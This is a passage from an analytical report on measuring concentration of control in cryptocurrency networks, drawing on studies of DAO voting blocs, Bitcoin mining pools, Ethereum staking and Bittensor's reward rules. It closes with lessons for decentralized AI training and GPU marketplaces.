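Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, proposed voting-bloc entropy, a measure that takes allies into account. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that makes decisions by votes on a blockchain, usually weighted by tokens, and often has a treasury. The measure sorts voters into blocs whose members gain or lose from the same outcomes, then calculates the entropy of the tokens across blocs instead of across accounts.

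In their main version, two voters belong to the same bloc if they prefer the same outcome in every vote, however strongly they feel about it. People who hardly care about any outcome form one further bloc. The entropy depends only on the largest bloc:

voting-bloc entropy = −log₂(share of the largest bloc)

The measure gives 1 bit for a bloc with half the tokens and 2 bits for one with a quarter. An owner who divides her tokens among a hundred accounts doesn't change the result, because they all have her interests. The measure also captures bribery, since voters who take a bribe want what the briber wants, and herding, in which people follow prominent members because votes are public.

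Treating people who don't care as a single bloc is harder to justify. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, a fuller version of the work, call this bloc the "inactivity whale" (a whale is a very large holder). Apathy does concentrate power. In their example, half of the tokens don't vote and the small holders who do vote favour a proposal two to one, yet large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can defeat it. But the formula gives the same 0.74 bits to a DAO where 60% of the tokens never vote as to one where a single person owns 60%, even though the single owner can pass any proposal and the absent voters only make it easier for an active minority to get its way.

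This affects advice as well as measurement. Fábrega and colleagues conclude that delegation, in which holders let someone else vote for them, usually makes a DAO more decentralized as long as no delegate becomes too big, because it breaks up the inactivity whale. Delegation may well be a good idea, but part of the measured improvement comes from having counted inactive holders as one party when they never acted together.

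More basically, nobody can observe what voters want. Fábrega and colleagues estimate it from voting records using the k-means algorithm, which sorts voters with similar records into a chosen number of groups. They use three groups, to match the options of yes, no and abstain, and analyze ten proposals at a time. With three groups, the entropy can't exceed about 1.58 bits, the value for three equal blocs, even if a DAO has a thousand voters who all want different things.

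Fábrega and colleagues tested the method on Uniswap, which holds an informal poll on a proposal before the binding vote. The poll is meant to build agreement, so they expected larger blocs, and therefore a lower estimate, in the binding vote. The estimate fell from 0.78 to 0.66 bits. This shows that the method detects agreement, but agreement has many causes. The poll may have weeded out bad proposals, leaving ones that independent people supported. They suggest giving less weight to proposals that nearly everyone favours, such as security fixes, which helps a little. They also warn that the scores don't directly support comparisons between DAOs.

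In the six-owner example, the result can depend heavily on the rule for identifying blocs. Suppose the company with 45% and the operator with 10% have voted the same way on nine of ten votes. If a bloc requires perfect agreement, they are separate, the largest bloc has 45% and the entropy is 1.15 bits. If the rule tolerates one disagreement, they form a bloc with 55%, the entropy is 0.86 bits, and the network has a ruling majority. The voting record alone can't show whether the tenth vote was a trivial one on which the company let its ally look independent, or the only one that mattered to either of them. Evidence of a shared investor, a contract or a common employee would be more informative than another ten votes.

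### The least decentralized layer

Regrouping accounts by owner is only one way to find the parties behind them. The layer-by-layer scheme of Ovezik and colleagues regroups the same resource several times. For example, a network's stake can be grouped by who owns it, who made the machines that handle it, which programs those machines run, and which countries' laws apply to it. If all six owners in the example run the same program, the Nakamoto coefficient is 2 by owner and 1 by program.

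Srinivasan and Lee scored Bitcoin and Ethereum by the lowest figure across six parts of each network: mining, software, developers, exchanges, node location, and currency ownership. Both scored 1 because most computers on each network ran a single program. Bitcoin would also have scored 1 at the time if they had counted countries with substantial mining capacity, since a crackdown in China could have affected more than half of its mining.

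The reasoning is sound where control of any one layer is enough to cause the harm and nobody can work around it. Some companies issue cryptocurrency tokens and promise that each is worth one dollar because they hold a dollar for it in a bank. Ovezik and colleagues fail these currencies on their Minimum Decentralization Test because a single company issues and redeems all of a currency's tokens. If that company stops redeeming them, holders can't get their dollars from it, however many computers keep the ledger.

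Elsewhere the rule can mislead, partly because a 1 at one layer may be much less dangerous than a 1 at another. For example, users can refuse a harmful update to a dominant program. Harding considers Bitcoin's single main program a protection, because rival versions might accidentally disagree and split the network, and they would divide the attention of the people who check for mistakes. Srinivasan and Lee took no position on this.

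The other problem is that some parties are easy to replace. Brown's *Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum* adds several newer parts of Ethereum to Srinivasan and Lee's list, including the specialist firms that assemble blocks for validators. A few of these firms could dominate the business, but if their system failed, validators' computers would go back to assembling blocks themselves. Brown therefore gives block assembly less weight, although the firms can still do some harm. He cites a finding that transactions they censored took about 68% longer to get into a block. He also gives less weight to services that bundle users' transactions, because a user with some technical skill can bypass them.

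Brown averages the layers' scores using a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root. Averaging brings back the problem that the lowest-figure rule was designed to avoid. Four equally weighted layers with Nakamoto coefficients of 1, 100, 100 and 100 get a combined score of about 32, which is too high for the layer that one party controls and too low for the other three. The weights are also hard to justify, and Ovezik and colleagues left choosing them to future research.

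Neither approach handles acts that require control of several layers. Suppose a rule change needs both a majority vote and a software release, and two parties control each. The lowest figure for any layer is 2, whether or not the same two parties control both. If they do, two parties are enough to make the change, but if there are four different parties, all four may have to cooperate. So a list of owners has to identify common owners across layers as well as within them.

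The training run with 1,000 volunteers and one coordinator shows what the lowest figure leaves out. Suppose each volunteer lends one machine, and one company designed the chips in all of the machines.

| Layer | Fewest parties with a majority | What they could do this week | How the others could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 501 volunteers | Slow the run by leaving | Recruit more volunteers |
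| Coordination | 1 company | Stop the run or exclude anyone from it | Restart it within days, if they have the code and recent weights |
| Chips | 1 company | Refuse to sell more chips | Keep using the chips they have; finding another supplier could take years |

Coordination and chips both score 1, although the coordinator could end the current run immediately and the chip designer could only limit future runs, unless it has a remote off-switch. The coordinator's score is also the same whether or not the volunteers have copies of the latest weights, even though volunteers with copies would lose only a few days if the coordinator left, and volunteers without them would lose the whole model. It is more useful to measure, for each of the four abilities that make up effective control, how few parties could use it and how long the others would need to replace them.

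## What measurements of cryptocurrencies found

Researchers have measured control of cryptocurrencies for about a decade, helped by public ledgers. Most find that a few parties could halt or censor the biggest networks. They disagree about how many parties it would take, usually because some count the owners of the machines and others count the services those owners have joined.

### Miners and their pools

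Gencer, Basu and colleagues (2018), in *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks*, estimated weekly mining power from the number of blocks each miner produced. Their data covered ten months from July 2016, when Ethereum still ran on proof of work. The four largest Bitcoin miners had more than 53% of the power on average, and the three largest Ethereum miners had 61%. Only 16 miners accounted for 90% of Bitcoin's power, and only 11 for 90% of Ethereum's. Gencer and colleagues remarked that an ordinary voting system with 20 members could be more decentralized and far cheaper to run.

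The measurements counted each mining pool as one miner, on the grounds that members do little to restrain the pool's operator. Three times in Bitcoin's history, a pool passed 51% of the mining power, and its members still didn't break it up.

Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, counted individual miners instead of pools. For most of the largest pools, they worked out how each pool paid its members and traced the rewards on the ledger to individual miners. At the end of 2020, the largest 55 to 60 miners had at least half of Bitcoin's mining capacity. The true number may be smaller, because about half of the capacity belonged to miners who collected their pay at exchanges or online wallets. Makarov and Schoar couldn't tell which of those addresses had the same owner, so they counted each one as a separate miner.

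The number also rises and falls with the price of bitcoin. In early 2018 it took as many as 250 miners to reach half, because high prices had drawn in small miners. When prices fall, the small miners leave and the large ones mostly stay, so the network is easiest to capture when the price is low.

The number of parties needed to control Bitcoin, four or 55, therefore depends on what they want to do and for how long. A pool operator can leave a transaction out of the next block without asking anyone. To keep doing so for months, the operator needs to retain its members, who can switch their machines to another pool. Makarov and Schoar stress that an operator's power depends on how easily members can move. The pool count is the better guide to the risk of short-term censorship, while the miner count is the better guide to the risk of an attack that would wreck the currency and make the miners'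 own equipment worthless.

### Pools that hand out the same work

Pool counts rely on the pools' own labels. A pool usually marks its blocks with a short tag, and Gencer and colleagues warned that a large pool might operate under several names so that its size doesn't alarm people.

The pseudonymous Bitcoin developer b10c found signs of something similar in *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024). A pool builds a template, an ordered list of the transactions it wants in the next block, and regularly sends its members a compressed fingerprint of it. These fingerprints are enough to compare pools. Two pools that build their templates independently rarely produce the same one, because they receive new transactions at slightly different moments. b10c recorded 690,000 of these messages between June and September 2024 and scored how much of each pair of pools' templates matched.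 Two pools that probably ran separate, unmodified software scored 1%. AntPool and Poolin scored 99%, and AntPool and BTC.com scored 98%.

AntPool had mined 24.8% of the previous month's blocks under its own name, less than Foundry's 31.3%. AntPool and the eight pools with some link to it or to each other had together mined 37.6%. But some of the links were weak. AntPool and Braiins scored only 32%, and b10c wrote that nobody had proved that one party controlled all nine pools.

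A bug later provided better evidence. In December 2024, AntPool, Poolin, Binance Pool, Braiins and Ultimus told their members to build a block that paid out more new bitcoin than the rules allow, so other computers would have rejected it. The first three specified the same amount to eight decimal places, and the other two shared a slightly different one. *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (b10c, 2025) found four such episodes up to March 2025. In the last, the pools spent about 35 seconds trying to mine an invalid block. b10c concluded that the same entity operates all of these pools.

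That may be an overstatement, because although the matching amounts are strong evidence that the pools used the same templates, a small pool could be buying templates from AntPool as a service. The distinction matters little for censorship, since whoever writes the template decides what goes into the block. mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends*, a chart of the group's size, lists 11 pools and is based on the assumption that the smaller ones don't build templates. Many still use their own tags and payment addresses, so no study of the ledger alone would detect the arrangement.

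b10c (2025) calculated in *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* that six template producers were mining more than 95% of Bitcoin's blocks by April 2025. Blocks tagged as AntPool's made up 19% of the total, but AntPool's group as a whole had more than 30%, as did Foundry. Together, Foundry and the AntPool group had controlled 60 to 70% of the mining power for the previous two years. In May 2017, when mining was at its least concentrated since pools took over, the top two pools had less than 30%.

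The pools in the AntPool group don't always act together. In August 2026, SpiderPool, a pool outside the group, mined two competing blocks almost simultaneously, so every other pool had to choose which to build on. b10c (2026), in *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853*, found that the group's pools didn't all choose the same block, and suspected that Poolin's templates came from a different machine than AntPool's. Either one company with two machines or a smaller pool with some independence could explain this.

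### Stakers and the services they use

Ethereum switched to proof of stake in September 2022. Running a validator requires locking up 32 ether, Ethereum's token, and one person can run as many validators as they can afford. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (Grandjean, Heimbach and Wattenhofer, 2023) grouped the 572,497 validators active in mid-May 2023 by who ran them. About 7,855 operators ran a single validator each, while the Coinbase exchange ran 81,165.

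Lido was hard to count because it collects customers' ether and divides it among 30 companies, which run the validators. Together the companies had 32.75% of the stake, just short of the third needed to stop Ethereum from finalizing blocks. If each company counts as a separate party, it took seven parties to stop finalization in May 2023 and 20 to form a majority. If Lido counts as one party, it took two parties to stop finalization at the time of the switch from mining to staking and three to form a majority, the same number that had made up a majority of mining power. With Lido as one party, the HHI in May 2023 was 0.13, equivalent to about eight equal holders, so stake was no less concentrated than mining power had been.

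Grandjean and colleagues published results that count Lido as one party and results that count its 30 companies separately. The companies run their own machines, so if one has an outage, the others keep going. But the same programs on the blockchain govern all of them, so someone who took over those programs would affect the whole 32.75%. The companies would also share the profits if Lido became big enough to exploit its position. Lido should therefore count as one party when assessing the risk of rule changes or collusion, but as 30 when assessing the risk of accidents.

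Large stakers have another advantage that their share of the stake doesn't measure. Ethereum chooses who will propose each block several minutes in advance. A party that knows it has several turns in a row can profit by arranging transactions across those blocks, for example by manipulating a price that other programs rely on. Grandjean and colleagues found that the same five parties proposed every run of four or more consecutive blocks: Kraken, Binance, Bitcoin Suisse, Coinbase and, if it counts as one party, Lido. The longest run was 13 blocks, which let one party decide what went into the ledger for just over two and a half minutes.

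Lido's share of Ethereum staking has fallen since then. ForkLog's *Lido's Share in Ethereum Staking Drops to 25%* (2025) reports that Lido held 25% in July 2025, Binance 8.3% and Coinbase 6.9%. Lido and Binance together held about a third. Another 19% belonged to unidentified validators, so the real shares could be higher.

Much of the new stake belongs to large institutions. Four Pillars, a research firm, explains that companies such as BitMine prefer to run their own validators or hire specialist firms. EconoTimes' *Bitmine Reports 86% of Ether Holdings Staked, Nears 5% Supply Goal* (2026) reports that BitMine had staked 86% of its roughly 6 million ether by late October 2026. All validators together had 43.8 million ether at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). BitMine therefore owns about 12% of the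 stake, although it may pay others to operate some of it.

Will Shannon, who manages Lido's relations with its operators, argues in Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026) that Coinbase, Kraken and Binance are now the dominant parties and "a lot scarier" for Ethereum than Lido. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a good part of the stake Lido lost did move to a few big holders. A fall in the largest share is good news only if the stake moves to many smaller ones.

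Ethereum is fairly typical of proof-of-stake networks. Trail of Bits calculated the minimum number of validators that could have halted each of nine such networks in August 2021. The minimum ranged from 25 of 1,041 validators on Avalanche to 2 of 100 on Polygon. It was 12 for Ethereum's staking network, which then ran alongside mining, but those 12 validators belonged to 4 depositors, so the figure should have been 4 if measured by effective control.

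### Votes held in tokens

Holders of a voting token can often change an application's fees or code. Ju and colleagues measured how such tokens were spread across wallets for several decentralized finance applications, which let people trade and lend without a bank. Some projects gave tokens away to early users, while others sold them to investors or paid them to people who supplied funds for trading. Despite these differences, the entropy soon settled between 3 and 4.5 bits, the same as for 8 to 23 holders with equal shares. Ju and colleagues infer that how a project hands out tokens has little lasting effect on who ends up with them.

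These figures don't rule out majority control by a single wallet. If one wallet held 51% of the tokens and 17 others shared the rest equally, the score would also be 3 bits. Balances show only who could vote, which is weak evidence of who decides.

### Hosting, networks and software

Besides counting the people who hold a resource, researchers have measured where a network's nodes run. Gencer and colleagues found in 2017 that 56% of Bitcoin's nodes and 28% of Ethereum's were on the networks of companies that rent out servers. In 2021, according to Trail of Bits, about half of Bitcoin's public nodes used German, French or American networks. The largest of these networks belonged to the hosting companies Hetzner, OVH, DigitalOcean and Amazon.

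Most Bitcoin nodes do very little. Trail of Bits estimated that there were about 59,000 in 2021, of which only 6 to 11% accepted connections from others. The four largest pools, which together had more than half of the mining power, each reached the network through a gateway node. Cutting off those four nodes would have done more damage, at least temporarily, than closing thousands of volunteers' nodes. The number of nodes is therefore a poor measure of who controls the network, as the number of volunteers was for SETI@home.

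An internet provider or hosting company could also weaken Bitcoin by delaying the spread of new blocks. Miners who haven't received the latest block waste effort building on an old one, which makes it easier for an attacker to outpace them. Trail of Bits calculated that ordinary delays in early 2021 had already lowered the share of mining power needed for a majority attack to about 49%. A delay of a few minutes would lower it to 40%, and one of just under an hour could lower it to 20%, which is low enough for Foundry or AntPool to carry out the attack alone.

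Some of the other network figures are less reliable. The claim that three internet providers carry 60% of Bitcoin's traffic comes from a 2017 study, and Trail of Bits gives the share of nodes using the anonymity network Tor as half in one place and a fifth in another. These figures are only rough evidence that a few providers matter a lot.

Shared software has done more visible harm than shared hosting. In June 2021, 21% of Bitcoin's nodes were running an old version of the main program with a known vulnerability. That August, Ethereum's developers hurriedly repaired a bug in its most popular program, but participants in several pools didn't install the new version, and three days later the ledger split between the old and new versions. In May 2023, bugs in two Ethereum programs, Prysm and Teku, briefly stopped the network from finalizing blocks on two days, as Grandjean and colleagues report,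 even though nobody with a third of the stake had decided to stop it.

Separate validators can also share a security weakness. In March 2022, thieves stole more than $625 million from Ronin, a blockchain used mainly for games, after breaking into five of its validators through a single vulnerability (cited in Ju et al.). Ronin's Nakamoto coefficient of five therefore overstated how many parties an attacker had to defeat separately.

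### Delaying sanctioned transactions

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes people's coins to hide where they came from. The sanctions became a test of whether a few companies could keep someone off a public ledger.

Most Ethereum validators get finished blocks from specialist firms called builders, through intermediaries called relays. The practice spread to more than 90% of blocks after the switch to proof of stake, and Ju and colleagues cite an estimate that it raises validators' rewards by over 60%. Some builders and relays refused to handle transactions covered by American sanctions. A validator in Argentina with no view on those sanctions could therefore publish a censored block by accepting the best offer.

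Sanctioned transactions still got through, but more slowly. Grandjean and colleagues cite a study by Wahrstätter and others, who found that these transactions waited 85% longer to get into a block. Brown cites a similar figure of 68%.

The delay is short because a transaction needs only one willing block producer, and on Ethereum a new one gets a turn every 12 seconds. If nine out of ten blocks excluded a transaction, it would wait ten blocks on average, or two minutes. If 99 out of 100 did, it would wait 20 minutes. Even a very concentrated group of builders can therefore do little more than inconvenience people this way, provided some validators get their blocks elsewhere. Keeping a transaction out permanently would take a majority that also refused to build on anyone else's block containing it, which would be much more hostile and visible to everyone.

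Something similar happened on Bitcoin on a smaller scale. In January 2025 b10c reported that 15 sanctioned transactions were missing from blocks that could have included them, and suspected that F2Pool was filtering them. F2Pool had about 10% of the mining power, and other pools included the transactions in the following blocks. The AntPool group and Foundry together had 60% or more of the mining power and could have excluded the transactions permanently if they had agreed to, but there is no sign that they tried.

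### Fifteen years of change

Ju and colleagues calculated entropy for seven blockchains over as much of their history as the data allowed, which was more than 15 years for Bitcoin. Block production became less concentrated on most of them, including Ethereum and Solana, but Bitcoin's has become more concentrated since late 2021. On BNB and Ronin, where validators need permission to join, entropy rose in sudden steps because those running the network decided to admit more validators. Someone who saw only the rising entropy might wrongly conclude that central control had weakened.

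They also counted the changes each programmer made to the blockchains' main software. This work spread to more people for years, then began to concentrate again, in mid-2020 for Bitcoin and in 2022 for the others. A single developer has written most of Ronin's code since mid-2022. In markets for digital collectibles, entropy averaged only 0.29 bits before 2022, when OpenSea handled nearly all the trade. It rose as high as 2.35 bits after a rival called Blur appeared. A single competitor seldom has such a large effect on concentration among miners or chipmakers.

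Bitcoin's entropy probably fell more steeply than the published figures indicate. Ju and colleagues identified block producers by the addresses that received the rewards, and many pools in the AntPool group kept their own addresses. The first of these pools began using AntPool's templates around the third quarter of 2022, according to mainnet.observer's estimate, and much of the concentration since then wouldn't appear in the data.

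For the same reason, nobody should draw a trend line through numbers from different studies.

| Network and date | Who counts as one party | Parties needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 2016–17 | Pool | 4 |
| Bitcoin, end of 2020 | Individual miner | 55–60 at most |
| Bitcoin, April 2025 | Group of pools with shared templates | 2 |
| Ethereum, 2016–17 | Pool | 3 |
| Ethereum, September 2022 | Staking service | 3 |
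| Ethereum, May 2023 | Company running the validators | 20 |

Bitcoin appears to become far more decentralized and then sharply less so, and Ethereum's decentralization appears to increase sevenfold in eight months. Most of each change comes from the middle column.

### What carries over to AI

People join pools and staking services largely because working alone is a nuisance or pays badly. For the same reasons, someone with one good graphics card who wants to help train a model will usually join a run that somebody else coordinates, and someone who wants to use a large open-weight model will often rent it from a company that hosts it. The number of coordinators or hosts then matters more than the number of participants, but even that number could overstate how many independent operators there are. Ten websites that offer the same model might all send their requests to one host, much as small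 pools passed on AntPool's templates, and customers would have trouble noticing.

The risks of shared software and hosting apply even more directly to decentralized AI, because they are common to any system of many computers. One bug can stop a thousand volunteers who use the same training program, as happened with Ethereum's validators.

Contributors may have less reason to form pools in AI than in cryptocurrency mining. Unlike small miners, contributors paid by the hour for a training run wouldn't need a pool to get a steady income, though they would still need a coordinator.

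The comparison with cryptocurrencies fails because copies of a model's weights don't have to agree with each other. A currency needs one ledger that everybody accepts, or people could spend the same coin twice. This is why a majority of miners or a third of the stake has so much power, and why the Nakamoto coefficient makes sense for currencies. If one company ran 60% of all the copies of an open-weight model, the coefficient would be 1, but the company could do nothing to the other 40%. An old copy of a model works as well as it did before even if only one person keeps it, whereas no shop will take coins from an old version of Bitcoin's ledger that one person carries on alone.

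Excluding someone is even harder with open weights than on a blockchain, because they can run a small enough model on their own computer without anyone's help, and no majority can overrule them. A sanctioned transaction still needs one willing block producer, whom a majority could in principle overrule.

Training is closer to a ledger, because everyone in a run has to work from the same or nearly the same weights, and someone has to merge the results. But a share of the machines counts as a share of the votes only if the run's rules let machine owners vote. Members who disagree can also leave and continue training if they have a copy of the weights, without persuading anyone else that theirs is the real model.

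Some AI projects combine the two. On Bittensor, the holders of a majority of the stake can decide who gets paid for a model, but they can't stop anyone who already has a copy from running it.

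## Ledger and registry records of decentralized AI networks

Bittensor's public ledger records what each participant stakes and earns, so researchers can measure concentration there much as they do on Bitcoin. Marketplaces that rent out other people's graphics processors (GPUs) publish far less, usually a count of machines.

### How Bittensor pays for AI work

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a small market for one kind of AI work, such as answering prompts or generating images. The creator of a subnet owns it and decides what the work is and how to test it. Miners do the work and validators score it. Other people can delegate TAO, the network's token, to a validator, which adds to the validator's voting weight and gives them a share of its earnings after commission.

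Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, describe the rules in force until February 2025. Every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes, the network split each subnet's new tokens: 41% to miners, 41% to validators and their delegators, and 18% to the subnet's owner. It divided the miners' part in four steps:

1. Each validator gives each miner a score.
2. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded. This stake-weighted median is the miner's ceiling.
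3. The network cuts any score above the ceiling down to the ceiling.
4. It multiplies each score by the validator's share of the stake and adds up the results. The miner's pay is proportional to this total.

In symbols, if Sᵢ is the share of stake behind validator i, Wᵢⱼ is its score for miner j and Cⱼ is the ceiling:

Rⱼ = sum over i of Sᵢ × min(Wᵢⱼ, Cⱼ)

miner j's share = Rⱼ / (sum of R over all miners)

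In the earlier example, six owners hold 45, 30, 10, 5, 5 and 5% of the stake. If the company with 45% gives its own miner 0.9 and everyone else gives it 0.1, too little stake backs the higher score, so the ceiling and the miner's total are both 0.1. If the holder of 10% also gives the miner 0.9, 55% of the stake backs that score, so the ceiling rises to 0.9 and the total to 0.54.

The two allies can do even more damage to a rival's miner by scoring it 0, which sets its ceiling at 0 and cancels any higher scores from the other 45%. A minority that tried this could reduce the miner's pay but not eliminate it. The ceiling therefore protects miners from a dishonest minority, but a majority can still decide what earns a reward and cut off any miner it dislikes.

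Validators earn through "bonds" to miners. A validator's bond to a miner is its share of all the stake-weighted scores for that miner, smoothed over time, and the bond pays in proportion to the miner's earnings. Scores above the ceiling weaken the bond. A validator's pay therefore grows with its stake and its agreement with large stakers. A validator that spots good work the large stakers have ignored earns little or nothing for it.

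### Two years of records

Lui and Sun collected 6,664,830 daily records of stake, earnings and scores on Bittensor from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025. The records cover all 64 active subnets and 121,567 wallets, about 23,000 of which were used to mine on some subnets and validate on others. Both authors work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI project, so they have an interest in how people see Bittensor, but the data are public and anyone can check their calculations.

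| Across 64 subnets | Stake | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Gini | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Median HHI (equal holders) | 0.089 (11) | 0.049 (20) |
| Median share of the richest 1% of wallets | 90% | 24% |

In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. Subnet HHIs ranged from 0.034, the same as for 30 equal holders, to almost exactly 1. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated, but the effect of age levelled off after six months at an HHI of about 0.08, the same as for a dozen equal holders.

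The Gini and the HHI seem to disagree. A Gini of 0.98 is close to the maximum, while 0.089 is below the 0.15 at which, by the American antitrust guideline that Lui and Sun cite, a market starts to count as even moderately concentrated. Both can be right, because wallets with no stake raise the Gini but not the HHI, as in the example of the 92 empty accounts. Imagine a subnet where 11 wallets hold equal stakes and all the others hold nothing:

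| Wallets in total | Gini | HHI | Share of richest 1% | Wallets needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.091 | 9% | 6 (6%) |
| 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.091 | 91% | 6 (0.6%) |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.091 | 100% | 6 (0.06%) |

The middle row is very close to the typical Bittensor subnet. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in the token of Chainlink, a data service for blockchains. Its Gini was 0.990, but its HHI was at most 0.056 (equivalent to about 18 equal holders) in all of their measurements.

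A Nakamoto coefficient is a number of parties, and it is 6 in every row of the table, so "under 1% of wallets" is not a Nakamoto coefficient. One percent of a subnet's wallets could be two wallets or 200. Some subnets in the study had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, but *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) reports that a subnet has room for only 256 participants at a time. Even if the limit used to be higher, those totals must include many wallets that had already left, so the percentages partly measure turnover.

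Lui and Sun also calculated the median by day, week and month, and it stayed near 1 to 2% of wallets. In a full subnet of 256, that would be about three to five wallets, which is probably the study's closest equivalent to a Nakamoto coefficient.

One person can own several of the wallets in a majority, in which case even three to five overstates the number of separate owners. But a validator's stake also includes tokens that belong to its delegators, who can move them elsewhere. As with Lido, the validator is the right party to count for decisions about this week's scores, while the delegators matter more over a longer period.

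A stake majority in a Bittensor subnet could decide who got paid but couldn't reverse payments, so Lui and Sun overstate its power when they call it a "51% attack" and compare it to a majority of Bitcoin's mining power. Bittensor's ledger ran on proof of authority, which The Block explains as a system where only selected participants could approve changes to the ledger. Control of the network's upgrade keys was separate from both subnet stake and the power to approve ledger changes.

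### Stake, pay and performance

Validators' rewards on Bittensor correlated more strongly with stake (0.80 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with performance (about 0.50). Miners' rewards also correlated more strongly with stake (0.50 to 0.80) than with performance (0.10 to 0.30). Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality.

These correlations are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it is plausible. The payment formula makes validators' earnings depend on their stake, so a high correlation is what the designers intended. The result for miners is stranger, because a miner's own stake doesn't appear in the formula. Lui and Sun think stake drives miners' earnings, but higher earnings could also increase stake. Maymin notes that miners and validators often stake their rewards, so a well-paid miner would end up with a large stake.

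A more basic problem is that the performance scores don't independently test whether the AI gave good answers. A miner's score measures how far validators agree that its work is trustworthy, and a validator's score measures how close its ratings are to the stake-weighted median. A useless miner could score well if the biggest validators agreed to rate it highly. This also weakens one proposed remedy, basing miners' pay partly on their trust scores. In Lui and Sun's tests, it raised the correlation between performance and pay by as much as 0.36, but validators would still supply the scores.

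### A cap on stake

Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile to make a majority harder to assemble. If 88% of wallets hold 10 tokens or fewer, a wallet with 1,000 tokens would count as if it had 10. Applied to the past records, the cap raised the median share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. Gentler schemes, such as counting the logarithm of each stake, only doubled or tripled that share.

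The owner of those 1,000 tokens could get around the cap by putting 10 in each of 100 wallets, so that all of them are counted, as Kwon and colleagues' result predicts. Lui and Sun tested the cap on records from a time when nobody had this reason to split their tokens, so the test can't show how owners would react.

The limit of 256 participants would make splitting a stake harder, but perhaps not hard enough. Twenty percent of 256 is about 51 wallets, so a rich owner who secured 51 places could hold the majority alone. Splitting the stake would also improve the published Gini and HHI, because both are calculated per wallet.

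### After the change to subnet tokens

The day after the records end, Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets. Until then, the 64 validators with the most stake had decided the split. Larger stakes counted for more, so Gaspar (2026), in *State of Bittensor*, believes that a far smaller group was effectively in charge. The change, called dynamic TAO, gave each subnet its own token, alpha, and a pool where people can exchange it for TAO. Alpha's price is the amount of TAO in the pool divided by the amount of alpha, and trades keep the product of the two amounts constant. At first, each subnet's share of the new TAO was proportional to its alpha price.

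In principle this lets any TAO owner influence the allocation by buying alpha, but a given purchase moves the price more in a small pool. If a pool holds 10,000 TAO and 100,000 alpha, the price is 0.1 TAO per alpha. A buyer who adds 1,000 TAO takes out about 9,091 alpha and raises the price by 21%, to 0.121. In a pool ten times as deep, the same purchase would raise the price by about 2%. Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, derives the rule that the percentage change in price is roughly twice the purchase divided by the TAO in the pool.

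The rule has changed twice since. In November 2025 Bittensor began allocating according to how much TAO was flowing into each subnet, and taostats' *Protocol Changes* lists a switch back to prices among the recent updates. No study of this period seems to be as thorough as Lui and Sun's, so the evidence is fragmentary.

Gaspar reports that on 1 May 2026 only 21.3% of all TAO was staked in subnets. Another 49.6% was on "root", a base subnet where stakers earn from the whole network without holding any particular alpha token. Most stakers had therefore not chosen among subnets, which left the holders of about a fifth of the tokens doing the job the 64 validators used to do. In many subnets, the largest 20 to 50 holders owned most of the alpha. Gaspar owns the firm that supplied some of these data and discloses that he would gain from more interest in Bittensor, which makes the unflattering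 figures a little more believable.

In a snapshot of one subnet on taostats' *Subnet Metagraph*, a validator's weight is its alpha plus 18% of its root TAO. The two largest validators have about 34% of the weight each, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 2 and the HHI is about 0.25, equivalent to four equal holders. If only alpha counted, the largest validator would have about 60% and could set miners' pay alone. Only the root stake, held by people who chose to stay out of individual subnets, prevents single-party control here, although almost half of that root weight is with the second-largest validator. This is one subnet of 128 and may not be typical.

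TAO Daily's *Taoswap Introduces New Subnet Indices to Measure Decentralization in Bittensor* gives a Nakamoto coefficient of 64 for another subnet, Bitcast, but that figure isn't comparable to the 2. It counts token holders, while the 2 counts the validators that set the scores. Bitcast may be less concentrated, but the two numbers can't show it, for the same reason that a count of Bitcoin's miners can't be compared with a count of its pools.

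The subnets also share validators. FlowSniper Research's *The Subnet Hierarchy* (2026) examined 25 of the largest validators and found that each worked on between 108 and 127 of the 128 subnets. A miner who has a dispute with several large validators on one subnet will probably encounter them again on another. FlowSniper's headline claim that four validators "win" 91% of subnets is based on which validators paid their stakers the highest yields and doesn't measure their share of power.

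Many subnets don't give miners the full 41%. According to Gaspar, by 16 April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of the tokens meant for miners, and only 20 destroyed none. Miners tend to sell what they earn, which hurt a subnet under the inflow-based rule, so the teams running subnets had a reason to pay them less.

In 2026 Bittensor restored some of large validators' influence over which subnets get money. According to Bittensor's *Root Reborn*, root validators had 5,437,066 TAO behind them but had been unable to use it to express a view. They now manage funds of subnet tokens for their stakers. Since the emission rule again depends on prices, a fund that buys a subnet's alpha should also raise that subnet's income. No purchase may leave more than a sixteenth of a fund in one holding, and the trades are public. Bittensor's list of protocol changes also includes an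 upcoming optional mode, "Null Consensus", in which the validator with the most stake sets miners' rewards. Any subnet that adopts it will have a Nakamoto coefficient of 1 for that decision.

### Counting graphics processors

Marketplaces such as Akash and io.net let people rent processors from many owners around the world, with payment partly in tokens. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the machines usually communicate over the public internet, which is slow. The marketplaces therefore best suit customers whose work fits on one machine or divides easily. The first problem in measuring who controls these networks is finding out how many machines exist.

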